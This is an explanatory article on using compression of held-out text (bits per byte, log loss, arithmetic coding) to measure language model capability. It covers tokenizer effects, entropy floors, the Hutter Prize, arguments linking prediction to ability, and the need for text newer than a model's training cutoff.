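# Held-out text compression as a measure of language model capability

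## Log loss, code length and bits per byte

Held-out text compression measures a language model by how well it predicts text that was not in its training data. A program that predicts a text well can also store it in a small file, and information theory gives the exact relation between prediction and file size. Researchers therefore report the result as a compressed size, either in bits per byte of the original text or as a percentage of its original size, with lower values being better. The idea goes back to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who estimated the entropy of written English in 1951 by having people guess a text letter by letter. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) point out in *Large language models and the entropy of English* that language models are trained on essentially the same task. The measure needs no questions or answer keys, and it correlates closely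 with benchmark scores among models trained only to predict text. That correlation does not hold for models that developers have since trained to follow instructions, reason at length or use tools.

### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, often a whole common word or a piece of a rarer one. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into these tokens. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which *Broken Tokens?* (2025) describes as starting from single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens in a large body of text into a new token. The tokenizer then applies the same merges in the same order to any new text, so the same text always yields the same tokens. According to *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024), a token covers about four bytes of ordinary prose.

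A language model takes the tokens so far and outputs a probability for each token in its vocabulary being the next one. Training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next. A base model has had only this training. Any later training is called post-training, which includes instruction tuning (training on example answers or human preferences so that the model follows requests) and reinforcement learning. Compression scores are mainly used for base models because post-training changes the next-token probabilities for purposes other than predicting ordinary text.

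The cost of one token is the negative logarithm, to base 2, of the probability the model gave it. A token with probability 1/2 costs one bit, a token with probability 1/4 costs two, and a token with probability 1/1000 costs about ten. The loss is the average cost over a text of N tokens:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position t and $x_{<t}$ is everything before it. The held-out loss is this average computed on text outside the training data. Many papers use the natural logarithm instead and give the loss in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.

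### From probabilities to a file

Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, turns these probabilities into a compressed file. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the tokens in the vocabulary, in a fixed order, giving each a share equal to its probability. It keeps the share of the token that occurs in the text, divides that share in the same way using the model's probabilities for the next token, and repeats this until the text ends.

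In this invented example, the text "The cat sat" consists of three tokens, to which a model assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5. The tokens listed before the correct one have a combined probability of 0.3 at the first step, 0.6 at the second and 0.2 at the third.

| Token | Probability | Interval after this token | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.2 | 0.300 to 0.500 | 2.32 |
| " cat" | 0.1 | 0.420 to 0.440 | 3.32 |
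| " sat" | 0.5 | 0.424 to 0.434 | 1.00 |

The last interval has a width of 0.01, the product of the three probabilities. To identify it in binary, the coder repeatedly halves the range from 0 to 1, writing 0 when it keeps the lower half and 1 when it keeps the upper half, until the remaining piece lies inside the interval. This takes eight halvings, and the resulting file is 01101101. A decoder with the same model reads the file as a binary fraction, about 0.426, and finds that it falls in the share belonging to "The". It then subdivides that share to recover " cat", and does the same again to recover " sat".

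The three log losses add up to 6.64 bits, and the compressed file is eight bits long. This gap hardly grows with longer texts. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) give the code length for an entire sequence as its total log loss, rounded up, plus one bit. A document with a total log loss of 10,000 bits therefore needs less than two extra bits. Rounding errors in computer arithmetic add a little more, but the addition is negligible at 32-bit or 64-bit precision. Evaluators therefore seldom write the compressed file, and instead run the model over the text once and add up the log losses.

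### Dividing by bytes instead of tokens

The loss for "The cat sat" is 6.64 bits over three tokens, or 2.21 bits per token. Suppose another model gives the whole text the same probability, 0.01, but its tokenizer splits the text into five tokens. Its compressed file would be just as long, yet its loss would be 1.33 bits per token. The second model looks much better only because its tokenizer makes smaller tokens.

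The usual remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text. Bits per byte is the total cost in bits divided by the size of the text in bytes, under the standard UTF-8 encoding. Since loss is an average over tokens, the conversion multiplies it by the number of tokens per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{bytes}} \times L$$

"The cat sat" is 11 bytes long, so both models score 0.60. *Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) gives a more realistic example, a small model with a loss of 2.6 nats per token on web text, where its tokenizer averages 3.92 bytes per token. A loss of 2.6 nats is 3.75 bits, and 3.75 divided by 3.92 gives 0.96 bits per byte. The number of bytes per token has to come from the evaluation text, because it varies with the type of text. The same tokenizer averages only 2.82 on mathematical web pages.

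Compression rate is the same quantity as a percentage. An uncompressed byte takes eight bits, so

$$\text{compression rate} = 100\% \times \frac{\text{bits per byte}}{8}$$

*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) reports a best overall compression rate of 6.00% for base models on recent text, which equals 0.06 × 8 = 0.48 bits per byte. The compression program gzip compresses Wikipedia text to 2.58 bits per byte, a rate of about 32%. Scores are comparable only on the same text, because source code is far more predictable than fiction, and a Russian letter takes two bytes while an English letter takes one.

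Older papers often report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Like loss per token, perplexity depends on how long the tokens are. At 0.48 bits per byte, a model whose tokens average four bytes has a perplexity of 3.8, and one whose tokens average five bytes has a perplexity of 5.3. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) therefore describes perplexity per token as biased against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences.

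Whatever the unit, the score also depends on how much context the model has for each token. Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models* gives an example in which the large version of GPT-2 gets a perplexity of 19.44 on a set of Wikipedia articles split into separate blocks of 1,024 tokens. The same model gets 16.44 on the same articles when the blocks overlap so that almost every token has at least 512 tokens of context.

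Bits per byte is not fully independent of the tokenizer, although many papers say it is. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this with models that have learned nothing and give every token the same probability. With a vocabulary of V tokens, such a model's loss is log₂ V bits per token. A larger vocabulary divides the text into fewer tokens but increases the loss on each one, and the two effects do not cancel. With 256 single-byte tokens, the score is exactly 8 bits per byte. On English web text, it falls to 3.24 with a vocabulary of about 24,000 and rises to 3.93 with about a million. The scores are below 8 because byte-pair encoding makes single tokens out of common strings, so even a uniform distribution over tokens gives common text a higher probability.

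The head start is real compression, so it should count when comparing how well whole systems predict a text. It is a defect when the aim is to credit the network alone, since all untrained models would then ideally tie. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no score can make them tie while also ranking the true distribution strictly first and giving equal scores to equal predictions. Two untrained models with different tokenizers generally make different predictions, so a score with the other two properties has to give them different scores.

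The choice of tokenizer still affects how well a trained model compresses text, and the effect can go either way. Delétang and colleagues trained small models on Wikipedia text and found that moving from single characters to a 20,000-token vocabulary improved the compression rate of a model with 200,000 parameters (22.9% to 19.3%) but worsened that of one with 38 million (6.4% to 9.0%). A change in compression doesn't necessarily mean a change in ability. Schaeffer and Koyejo compared 85 versions of one network, trained on the same documents with different tokenizers, and found only weak correlations between bits per byte and task scores. The strongest was −0.30, on a set of school mathematics problems. The task scores were noisy, which would weaken any correlation. Even so, a small gap in bits per byte between models with different tokenizers is poor evidence that one is more able.

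### The part of the loss that no model can remove

Some of the loss is the model's fault and some of it comes from the text. Suppose that after a certain opening half of all writers would continue with "mat" and half with "sofa". Even a perfect predictor pays one bit here, because the choice is open. A model that gives "mat" 0.8 and "sofa" 0.2 pays 1.32 bits on average. The one bit is the entropy of the text, and the extra 0.32 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the true distribution. Their sum is the cross-entropy, which the measured loss estimates:

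$$H(P,Q) = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

P is the distribution the text comes from, and Q is the model. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P.

Nobody knows the entropy term for real text. Computing it would require the true probability of every continuation in every context, and a long context normally occurs only once, with one continuation. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) notes that a model's loss on a word cannot be separated into entropy and excess without asking humans. A model's score does provide an upper bound on the entropy, since the entropy cannot exceed the average code length of any model.

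That bound can keep falling as the context gets longer. Shannon thought that the entropy per letter levelled off once a reader had seen about 100 letters. Scheibner and colleagues measured code length with four language models and found that on web text it was still falling at around 10,000 characters of context. Their results are compatible with an old conjecture that the entropy per character shrinks towards zero in long enough texts, although poetry seemed to reach a plateau.

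Another approach extrapolates from models of different sizes. As models grow, loss tends to fall along a smooth curve towards a constant floor. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) interprets this floor as the entropy and the shrinking remainder as the divergence. This assumes that a model with unlimited size, data and computation would match the distribution exactly. The estimated floor also depends on which models are included in the fit. On the texts behind the 6.00% score, Tan and colleagues get a floor of 5.33% from all their models and 5.02% from only the best at each size. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) chose a floor of 0.46 bits per byte for web text from August 2026 and repeated their fits with values from 0.38 to 0.48.

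Models can be ranked by loss without knowing the entropy of the text, because the entropy is the same for every model and cancels when losses are subtracted. The difference between two models' losses is therefore the difference between their divergences from the true distribution. Judging how big an improvement is does require the entropy, since it is the lowest expected loss any model can reach. Going from 0.50 to 0.48 bits per byte removes a fifth of the avoidable loss if the entropy is 0.40, and two fifths if it is 0.45.

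### Weights and alternative tokenizations

Unpacking a file compressed with a language model requires the model itself, so the model's size can be counted as part of the compressed size. Delétang and colleagues compressed one gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size with Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Adding the model's weights, at two bytes per parameter, raises the figure to 14,008%. By that measure gzip does far better, and a large model saves space only on terabytes of text.

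Compression contests count the size of the decompressor because an entrant could otherwise hide the text inside it. Held-out evaluation guards against this by using text the model has never seen, so leaving out the weights is reasonable as long as the text really is new. (Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so its 8.3% is not a clean held-out score.) Without the weights, the score measures prediction with no penalty for model size.

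The score also counts only one of the ways to split a text into tokens. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* of a vocabulary containing a, b, c, ab, ca and cab. The string "cab" can then be split as cab, ca + b, c + ab or c + a + b. The tokenizer always produces the same split, but the model gives some probability to the others, and the true probability of the string is the sum over all four. The number of possible splits grows exponentially with length, so evaluators score only the standard one and slightly overstate the code length. Cao and Rimell (2021) argued in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* for scoring the sum instead, especially on text unlike the training data.

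In practice the error is small. Chirkova and colleagues estimated the sum by sampling alternative tokenizations for two models, GPT-2 and the multilingual BLOOM. The correction was usually below 0.5% of the score, for example 0.45% for GPT-2 on Wikipedia and 0.10% for BLOOM on French. It reached 1.3% for BLOOM on Basque and 2% for GPT-2 on transcribed speeches. Rare and complex words accounted for much of the gap. Corrections of that size could change the ranking of two models that are nearly tied on unusual text, but not of models whose scores are several percent apart.

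## Why better text prediction should bring more ability, and where the argument is weak

Held-out loss directly measures only how well a model predicts text. The case for treating it as a measure of ability as well is older than modern language models, and it has three premises:

1. Predicting text and compressing text are the same task.
2. Past a certain point, a program can compress text further only by modelling what produced it, such as facts about the world and the reasoning and intentions of writers.
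3. A system with such a model can use it to carry out tasks.

Prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent, but the claims about modelling the world and about using that model are empirical and much less certain.

### Prediction and compression as one task

Arithmetic coding turns any predictor into a compressor, and any compressor can also be used as a predictor. Delétang and colleagues did this with gzip by adding each possible next byte to the text so far and measuring how much the compressed file grew. A byte that lengthens the file by two bits gets a probability of 1/4, and one that lengthens it by five bits gets 1/32.

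Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), used the same equivalence with a person as the predictor. In one test, the subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, was told the right letter after each mistake, and got 89 of 129 letters right. Shannon then rewrote the passage with a dash in place of each correctly guessed letter. The rewritten passage contained the same information as the original, because an identical twin of the subject, who would make exactly the same guesses, could restore the original from it. Similarly, a second copy of a language model can decompress a file because it makes the same predictions as the copy that compressed it.

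To estimate the entropy of English, Shannon had the subject keep guessing until each letter was right. With 100 letters of context, the first guess was correct for 80 letters out of 100 and the second for another 7. If $q_i$ is the share of letters that took i guesses, the entropy per letter, F, lies between two bounds:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{27} i\,(q_i-q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; F \;\le\; -\sum_{i=1}^{27} q_i\log_2 q_i$$

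The upper bound is the average number of bits needed to encode each guess count, and the twin could restore the text from those counts. The lower bound is the smallest entropy compatible with the counts, and it strictly holds only for an ideal guesser. For an alphabet of 26 letters and the space, the lower and upper bounds were 3.19 and 4.03 bits with no context, and 0.6 and 1.3 bits with 100 letters of context.

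Unlike Shannon's estimate, which depends on the person guessing, Kolmogorov complexity measures information without relying on any particular predictor. The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then stops. The first thousand decimals of π look random, but their complexity is low because a short program can calculate them. Changing the programming language changes the complexity by at most a constant that is the same for all strings.

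Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, applies this idea to prediction. It averages the predictions of all possible programs, giving a program of ℓ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so that short programs count most. For any rival predictor q with a program of ℓ(q) bits, the probability S that Solomonoff induction gives to a text x satisfies

$$-\log_2 S(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 q(x) + \ell(q)$$

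If a rival predictor's program is a million bits long, Solomonoff induction needs at most a million more bits than the rival to encode a text, however long the text is. In this sense it is the best possible predictor and compressor.

No computer can run it, or calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2006) gives a short proof. Suppose a program could calculate the complexity of any string. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity of at least 10,000 bits. But that program would be much shorter than 10,000 bits, so the string it printed couldn't be that complex.

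Real predictors have limited computing power, which changes what they can find in a text. Another of Mahoney's examples is a file of a billion zeros encrypted with the key "foobar". One sentence describes the file completely, yet it looks random to anyone without the key. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines information relative to an observer with limited computation. It divides information into structure the observer can learn, called epiplexity, and content the observer cannot predict.

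### Does better compression require a model of the world?

The Hutter Prize's FAQ page, *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, illustrates the claim with a passage about HTML and XML that has twelve words missing. Simple pattern matching is enough to guess some of them, because the same phrases occur nearby. Filling one gap with "two" requires counting the types of reference listed later in the sentence. Another gap needs "SGML", the name of an older markup language, which a reader has to know already. A program that filled all the gaps with high probability would have to combine grammar, counting and factual knowledge.

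The Hutter Prize is an attempt to put the idea into practice. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher, set it up in 2006 and pays for improvements in compressing a fixed extract from Wikipedia, which has been one gigabyte long since 2020. According to the prize's page, *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll compressed the extract to 110,793,128 bytes in September 2024, including the decompressor. That is 0.89 bits per byte, 5% less than the 2019 baseline.

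It's hard to tell whether the programs that win the Hutter Prize understand more than their predecessors. In the talk *The Hutter Prize*, Fraser (2026) asked whether they learn syntax, meaning or just formatting, and suspected that recent entries are overfitted to the single file used for the prize. In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize* (2026), the essayist Gwern Branwen wrote that the prize has had almost no influence on mainstream AI after 20 years, and blamed the rule that counts the decompressor's size. Under that rule, a model that is one terabyte larger than another and saves 0.01 bits per byte breaks even only after compressing 800 terabytes of text. One recent submission, *cmix-obias*, includes a pretrained neural component with 23,002 bytes of weights, while Chinchilla 70B's weights take up 140 gigabytes.

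Delétang and colleagues found the same trade-off in small models trained on Wikipedia. For each amount of text there was a best model size, beyond which the extra weights took up more space than they saved. The weights don't have to be stored if the compressor and decompressor start with the same untrained network and train it on each piece of text after encoding or decoding it. The total then includes the training program instead of the weights. The Hutter Prize FAQ reports excellent results from large networks used in this way, but they were too slow for the contest.

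The guarantees of Solomonoff induction depend on penalizing longer programs. Held-out loss doesn't count the size of the model's weights, so those guarantees don't apply to it. The contest's rules exclude large models, so its results can't establish what happens in them either.

### Wording and the decisive token

A lossless compressor has to encode every detail of a text, including many that have little to do with facts or reasoning. A writer may choose "big" or "large", make a typo, or mention one of several equally relevant points. *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gives synonyms and the positions of typos as examples of fundamentally unpredictable details. A model can still learn how often writers prefer each option, which lowers its loss without making it any better at reasoning.

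Mahoney thought that the choice of wording adds few bits to a text. If there are 1,000 equally likely ways to express an idea in a sentence, specifying one takes log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. At one bit per character, roughly Mahoney's estimate for English, a 100-character sentence takes 100 bits, so wording accounts for a tenth of them. But the figure of 1,000 was an assumption, and wording's share rises as models improve. At 0.48 bits per byte, the same sentence takes 48 bits, and wording accounts for about a fifth. With a million possible wordings, it would account for about two fifths, and the choice of what to mention next takes further bits. Most of the bits that the best models still need may well encode choices like these, though nobody knows the true number of alternatives.

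Even if wording accounted for a smaller share of the bits, the tokens that test reasoning could have very little effect on the total. Suppose a model needs 2,000 bits to encode a medical case report of about 1,000 tokens, which describes a patient's symptoms and test results and then names the disease. If an improved model raises the probability of the correct name from 0.1 to 0.9 and predicts everything else exactly as before, that token takes 0.15 bits instead of 3.32. This saves 3.2 bits, or 0.16% of the total.

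The improvement is enormous for anyone who wants a diagnosis, because the model now names the right disease nine times out of ten instead of once. Yet a model with no medical knowledge could save the same 3.2 bits by giving each of the 1,000 tokens a 0.22% higher probability (0.2505 instead of 0.25, for example). The saving is also smaller than the tokenization error that Chirkova and colleagues estimated for GPT-2 on Wikipedia. A model that had learned to diagnose would probably also predict the treatment and the doctor's explanation better, so the total saving would be larger, but still a small part of the 2,000 bits.

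### Small late gains

Defenders of the argument can accept this arithmetic. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen described how a model that predicts text one character at a time might improve with training. Learning how common each letter is reduces the loss from 8 bits per character to about 5, and learning to spell reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. After that, each improvement reduces the loss only slightly because the remaining mistakes are rare.

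One of the essay's examples is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that chooses between "he" and "she" at random needs one bit to encode the choice, which is only 0.014 bits per character over the whole sentence. Branwen estimated that subtler mistakes, such as a character who is alive and then dead ten sentences later, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. In Branwen's words, "the last bits are deepest": if strong models have already learned the common patterns, the little left to gain may be largely knowledge and reasoning.

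The argument's weak point is its assumption that the last bits mostly involve reasoning. The essay *Whence the Fractals in our Stars* (2026) attributes the smooth fall in loss to increasingly rare features in natural data, but these also include obscure names and the habits of particular websites. A forum post called *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* similarly objects that a model lowers its loss by learning as many patterns as it can, including many that people don't care about. Branwen also saw reason for doubt, since a model might keep absorbing facts and surface patterns without ever learning to reason.

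One way to test the reply would be to sort held-out tokens by what it takes to predict them. Some are free choices of wording, some depend on a memorised fact, and others follow from the preceding text only by inference. If the reply is right, the tokens that need inference should account for a growing share of the improvement as loss falls. Scheibner and colleagues found that models become nearly certain about an increasing fraction of characters as the context gets longer, so the remaining loss is concentrated in fewer places. That leaves fewer characters to examine, but a character can be hard to predict either because it requires reasoning or because the writer was free to choose.

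A more direct experiment would train models of the same size on the same amount of text, with more factual material for some and more worked reasoning for others. Researchers could then check whether models with equal loss solve the same number of new problems. The correlation between loss and benchmark scores among base models fits the reply, but it isn't specific evidence for it, because larger models trained on more data improve at wording, facts and reasoning together.

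Finzi and colleagues provide some evidence that a model can learn more structure despite having a worse loss. Their simple estimate of learned structure is the area between the training loss curve and the final loss. On pure noise the curve stays flat and the area is zero, whereas a long, gradual fall indicates that the model has learned a lot of structure. Presenting the same data in a different order sometimes led to a worse training loss, more learned structure and better performance on unfamiliar tasks. However, different orders pose different prediction problems, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of two models with unequal loss on the same held-out text would be.

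### Knowing a distribution and acting on it

Mahoney's argument for the link between compression and ability starts from a perfect model of human text. In 1999, in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, Mahoney argued that optimal text compression is harder than passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a written conversation. A program that knows the probability P of every string can calculate how likely a person is to answer question q with a:

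$$P(a \mid q) = \frac{P(qa)}{P(q)}$$

Here qa is the question followed by the answer. If the program draws its answers from this distribution, a judge can't tell them from a person's. The argument is sound for a perfect model if, as Mahoney assumes, people share one distribution. It doesn't show how much ability an imperfect model gains when its loss falls by 1%.

Imitating people well also doesn't guarantee doing a task well. If most people who write about a subject repeat a misconception, the model with the lowest loss will give that misconception a high probability. For this reason, Hutter's own theory of ideal intelligence, AIXI, combines Solomonoff induction, which makes the predictions, with decision theory, which selects the actions expected to bring the most reward. The Hutter Prize FAQ likewise describes prediction as key to acting well, and relies on decision theory to turn predictions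 into actions. A base model only predicts, so it may follow an exam question with another exam question, because that often comes next in its training data.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) warns that a good next-token predictor may still be poor at planning. Part of the problem is that evaluators calculate loss by giving the model the true text up to each token, so a wrong prediction never affects the next one. When the model writes a solution, it has to continue from its own mistakes. A model that makes an uncorrected error on 1% of steps completes a 100-step solution without error only 37% of the time, if the errors are independent.

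Delétang and colleagues found that a language model could compress images better than PNG, an image format, yet generate them poorly. Chinchilla 70B, trained mainly on text, compressed small greyscale image patches to 48.0% of their original size according to the results table (the abstract gives 43.4%), compared with 58.5% for PNG. But when the researchers gave Chinchilla the left half of each row of an image and had it generate the rest, the result was incoherent, though less noisy than gzip's. The researchers note that there is no strong theoretical guarantee that good compression leads to good samples, although in practice lower loss often improves them.

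Average loss can also hide abilities that become useful with repeated attempts. In the case report, the weaker model gives the correct disease a probability of 0.1, so ten independent samples would include it about 65% of the time. That helps only if something else can recognise the right answer. Coverage measures how often a model gives good answers enough probability for a fixed number of samples to find them, so it is more relevant here than average loss.

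Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Davidmanheim cites an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, a list of large numbers each followed by its two prime factors. A writer can choose the primes first and multiply them, but a model reading from left to right has to factor each number to predict what comes next. Essays and computer code can pose a milder version of this problem, because writers often revise the beginning after finishing the end. High loss on such text may therefore reflect a harder task than the writer faced.

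People are the clearest counterexample to a general link between prediction and ability. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compared people with small models on web text. People predicted worse than GPT-2-large, a 2019 model with fewer than a billion parameters, even though they could reason about the text far better. They had higher perplexity and also picked the correct next token less often, so difficulty in stating probabilities doesn't fully explain the result. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* points out that the models may have had an advantage from storing more general knowledge.

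This counts against the Hutter Prize FAQ's suggestion that a program which compresses Wikipedia better than a person should also be smarter. Loss and ability could still be closely related among models of the same kind, which make predictions in similar ways.

### Which loss brings which ability?

Even if lower loss does bring more ability, the argument doesn't show at what loss a model will be able to do a particular task. A commenter replying to Davidmanheim on LessWrong asked what loss would correspond to innovative neuroscience research, and how anyone could know before reaching it. The commenter granted that an extremely low loss implies a great ability to imitate patterns, but thought moderate improvements might or might not produce useful abilities. Davidmanheim strongly agreed, and was surprised that loss and ability correlate as well as they do when developers have optimised loss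 so heavily.

Branwen had conceded much the same in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, despite arguing that larger models would be far more capable. Extrapolating from GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020, Branwen projected that a thousand times more computation would reduce the loss from about 1.73 to 1.24 nats per token. Branwen didn't know what a model with that loss could do, and knew of nobody who did.

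## Why the text must be newer than the training data

A model can have a low loss on a text because it memorised the text during training, because it knows the events, names and vocabulary of the period the text comes from, or because it is good at predicting unfamiliar text. Evaluators want held-out loss to measure only the last of these. Memorisation distorts the measurement most, because a model that can reproduce a page word for word needs almost no bits to encode it.

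Developers train on so much of the public web that outsiders can rarely show that an old text was missing from the training data. Evaluators therefore prefer post-cutoff text, which first appeared after the training cutoff (the date of the newest training data) of every model they compare. No model can have memorised such text, but some models' training data may contain more information about its period. A model with data up to 2025 has an advantage in predicting 2026 news over a model whose data stops in 2022, even if the two predict text equally well in general.

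### Loss before and after the cutoff

According to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models of historical Polish, Lazaridou and colleagues showed in 2021 that language models do worse on text from after their training period, and that making them larger doesn't solve the problem. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) examined the change month by month, measuring how well 14 base models compressed text from January 2017 to November 2023. The text included 500 Wikipedia articles as they stood each month, BBC front-page news, new or heavily changed code files from 75 GitHub projects, and scientific papers.

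Their clearest comparison is between two generations of Meta's open models. Most of LLaMA's training data dates from 2020 or earlier, while Llama-2's runs to September 2022. Both compressed news from before 2020 about equally well. LLaMA's compression rate then worsened, while Llama-2's stayed level until September 2022 and rose sharply afterwards. The rates for the largest version of each model show how much the change depends on the type of text:

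| Text | LLaMA-65B, 2017–2022 | LLaMA-65B, 2023 | Llama-2-70B, 2017–2022 | Llama-2-70B, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.57% | 4.67% | 3.37% | 4.00% |
| BBC news | 7.24% | 7.99% | 6.66% | 7.37% |
| Code | 3.30% | 3.76% | 3.50% | 3.77% |
| Scientific papers | 8.39% | 8.38% | 8.30% | 8.24% |

On Wikipedia, LLaMA-65B's compression rate rose by 31% and Llama-2-70B's by 18%. The paper's text gives 20% for LLaMA-65B, which doesn't match its table. On news, both rates rose by about 10%, and on scientific papers neither rose. The table understates how much LLaMA-65B's compression worsened, because the earlier period includes two years of text from after the model's training cutoff.

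Because gzip has no training data, its results help show whether the text itself became harder to compress. Its rate on news rose by 2%, so harder text may explain a small part of the models' decline there. The language models also got worse on code, even though gzip's rate there fell by about 10%.

The Wikipedia figures probably reflect a lot of memorisation. Over the whole period, LLaMA-65B needed half as many bits as LLaMA-7B on Wikipedia, but only 9% fewer on scientific papers. LLaMA-65B's Wikipedia score of 4.67% for 2023 also partly reflects older text, because the test used versions of the same 500 articles throughout, and the 2023 versions must have kept many older sentences.

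Li and colleagues treat a small rise in compression rate after the cutoff as a sign of robustness, but the rise can also be small because the model compressed the older text poorly too. InternLM-7B's rate on Wikipedia rose by only 0.03 percentage points, to 9.99%, the worst rate of any language model in the test.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, built a similar test, FreshBench, which combines new text with questions about future events. They used each model's release date as its cutoff, and compared its loss on text from the six months before release with its loss on text from up to a year after. Overall, loss rose over time on BBC news but stayed flat on Wikipedia. GPT-4o classified about 500 samples for them, and labelled 92% of the BBC texts as recent and 98% of the Wikipedia texts as historical. One of their examples, a new Wikipedia article called "History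 of India", contains little that a model couldn't have learned earlier.

FreshBench's loss results for individual models are less consistent. Of the 31 models listed for BBC news, 17 had a lower average loss after release than before. Three versions of Llama-2 improved by 7% to 8% after three months, but after six months they were about 3% worse than at the start. The models hadn't changed, so the most likely cause is the choice of articles, since each sample contained only 50. Using release dates also weakens the comparison. Models usually come out months after their training data ends, so some of the text from before release was probably new to them too.

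The forecasting part of FreshBench has 2,769 questions from the website Good Judgment Open, such as what President Biden's approval rating would be on a certain date. GPT-4o correctly answered 62% of the questions that closed before its release and 39% of those that closed afterwards. LLaMA-3.1-405B's accuracy fell from 50% to 41%. Training data can contain the answers to the earlier questions, so these declines combine the loss of remembered answers with the difficulty of predicting events further past the end of the training data.

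### How much a later cutoff helps

Researchers can study knowledge of a period more directly with models trained only on text from before a known date. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model on classical Chinese books selected as written before 1840. The test text was a set of imperial annals that covered 1645 to 1911 but were compiled in the twentieth century, so the model could not have memorised them. Liu divided the model's bits per character on the annals by those of Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model. This ratio rose from 0.96 for events up to 1820 to 1.33 for events after 1840, a factor of 1.38. For four other modern models, the ratio changed by a factor of between 0.99 and 1.01.

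The change was gradual and began before 1840 because the court chronicles, which dominate the later part of the training data, end in 1820. For the earlier years, the training data included many of the annals' sources, so the test measures how much of a period's written record a model's training data contains. A single cutoff date can therefore hide large differences between sources.

A model can also know more about a period without being more capable. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models of equal size on equal amounts of web text, with a different cutoff for each year from 2013 to 2024. Each model's perplexity trend reversed at its cutoff, yet after instruction tuning, the models' average scores on seven ordinary benchmarks ranged only from 39.4 to 41.8. Two such models could therefore differ widely on recent news while performing similarly on everything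 else.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured this effect with small models trained on web text from single years. If L(s,t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s, the excess loss is

$$\Delta L(s,t)=L(s,t)-L(t,t)$$

Subtracting the loss of a model trained on the test year removes the difficulty of that year's text. The remaining excess loss grew with the distance between the training and test years, and it grew faster when the test text was newer than the training text, as it always is in post-cutoff tests.

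The advantage of recent data also varies by type of text. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, retrained a 3-billion-parameter model about every two years on dated web pages and compared each version with one trained on data up to July 2024. On text from after their own cutoffs, the older versions' loss was higher than the July 2024 version's by an average of 0.107 nats per token on news, 0.066 on Wikipedia, 0.196 on the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, and 0.015 on that of NumPy, which dates from 1995. The older versions had also trained on fewer tokens, so not all of the difference comes from age.

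An excess of 0.107 nats means 11% higher perplexity. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) reports a larger difference of 30% between a model trained on past news and one adapted to more recent data.

A later training cutoff doesn't guarantee a lower loss on news, since the choice of training data matters too. In the Uncheatable Eval results of Tan and colleagues, Llama-2-13B compresses news from July 2026 to 7.99% of its original size, better than the much newer Qwen3-14B at 8.35%. Qwen3-14B still does better on average across all types of text.

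### Old text and uncertain cutoffs

A page with a new date may contain old text. News stories repeat background paragraphs, software projects copy code, and websites republish articles. Web crawl dates are especially unreliable because they show when a program collected a page, and Yan and colleagues note that a page collected in 2015 may date from the 1990s. Filtering by crawl date keeps future text out of a training set, but it doesn't ensure that a test set contains only new text. Evaluators need the date of first publication, and they should also remove passages that appear in older collections.

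The training cutoff can be just as uncertain. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares developers' stated cutoffs with dates inferred from tests of the models' knowledge. For Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic stated January 2025, the model's own answer was April 2024, and the benchmark detected two boundaries, in February 2023 and December 2024. The paper lists no stated cutoff for several Amazon and DeepSeek models.

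Loss alone is a poor way to estimate a model's training cutoff. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), estimates based on perplexity missed the cutoffs of 13 base models by 2.71 years on average.

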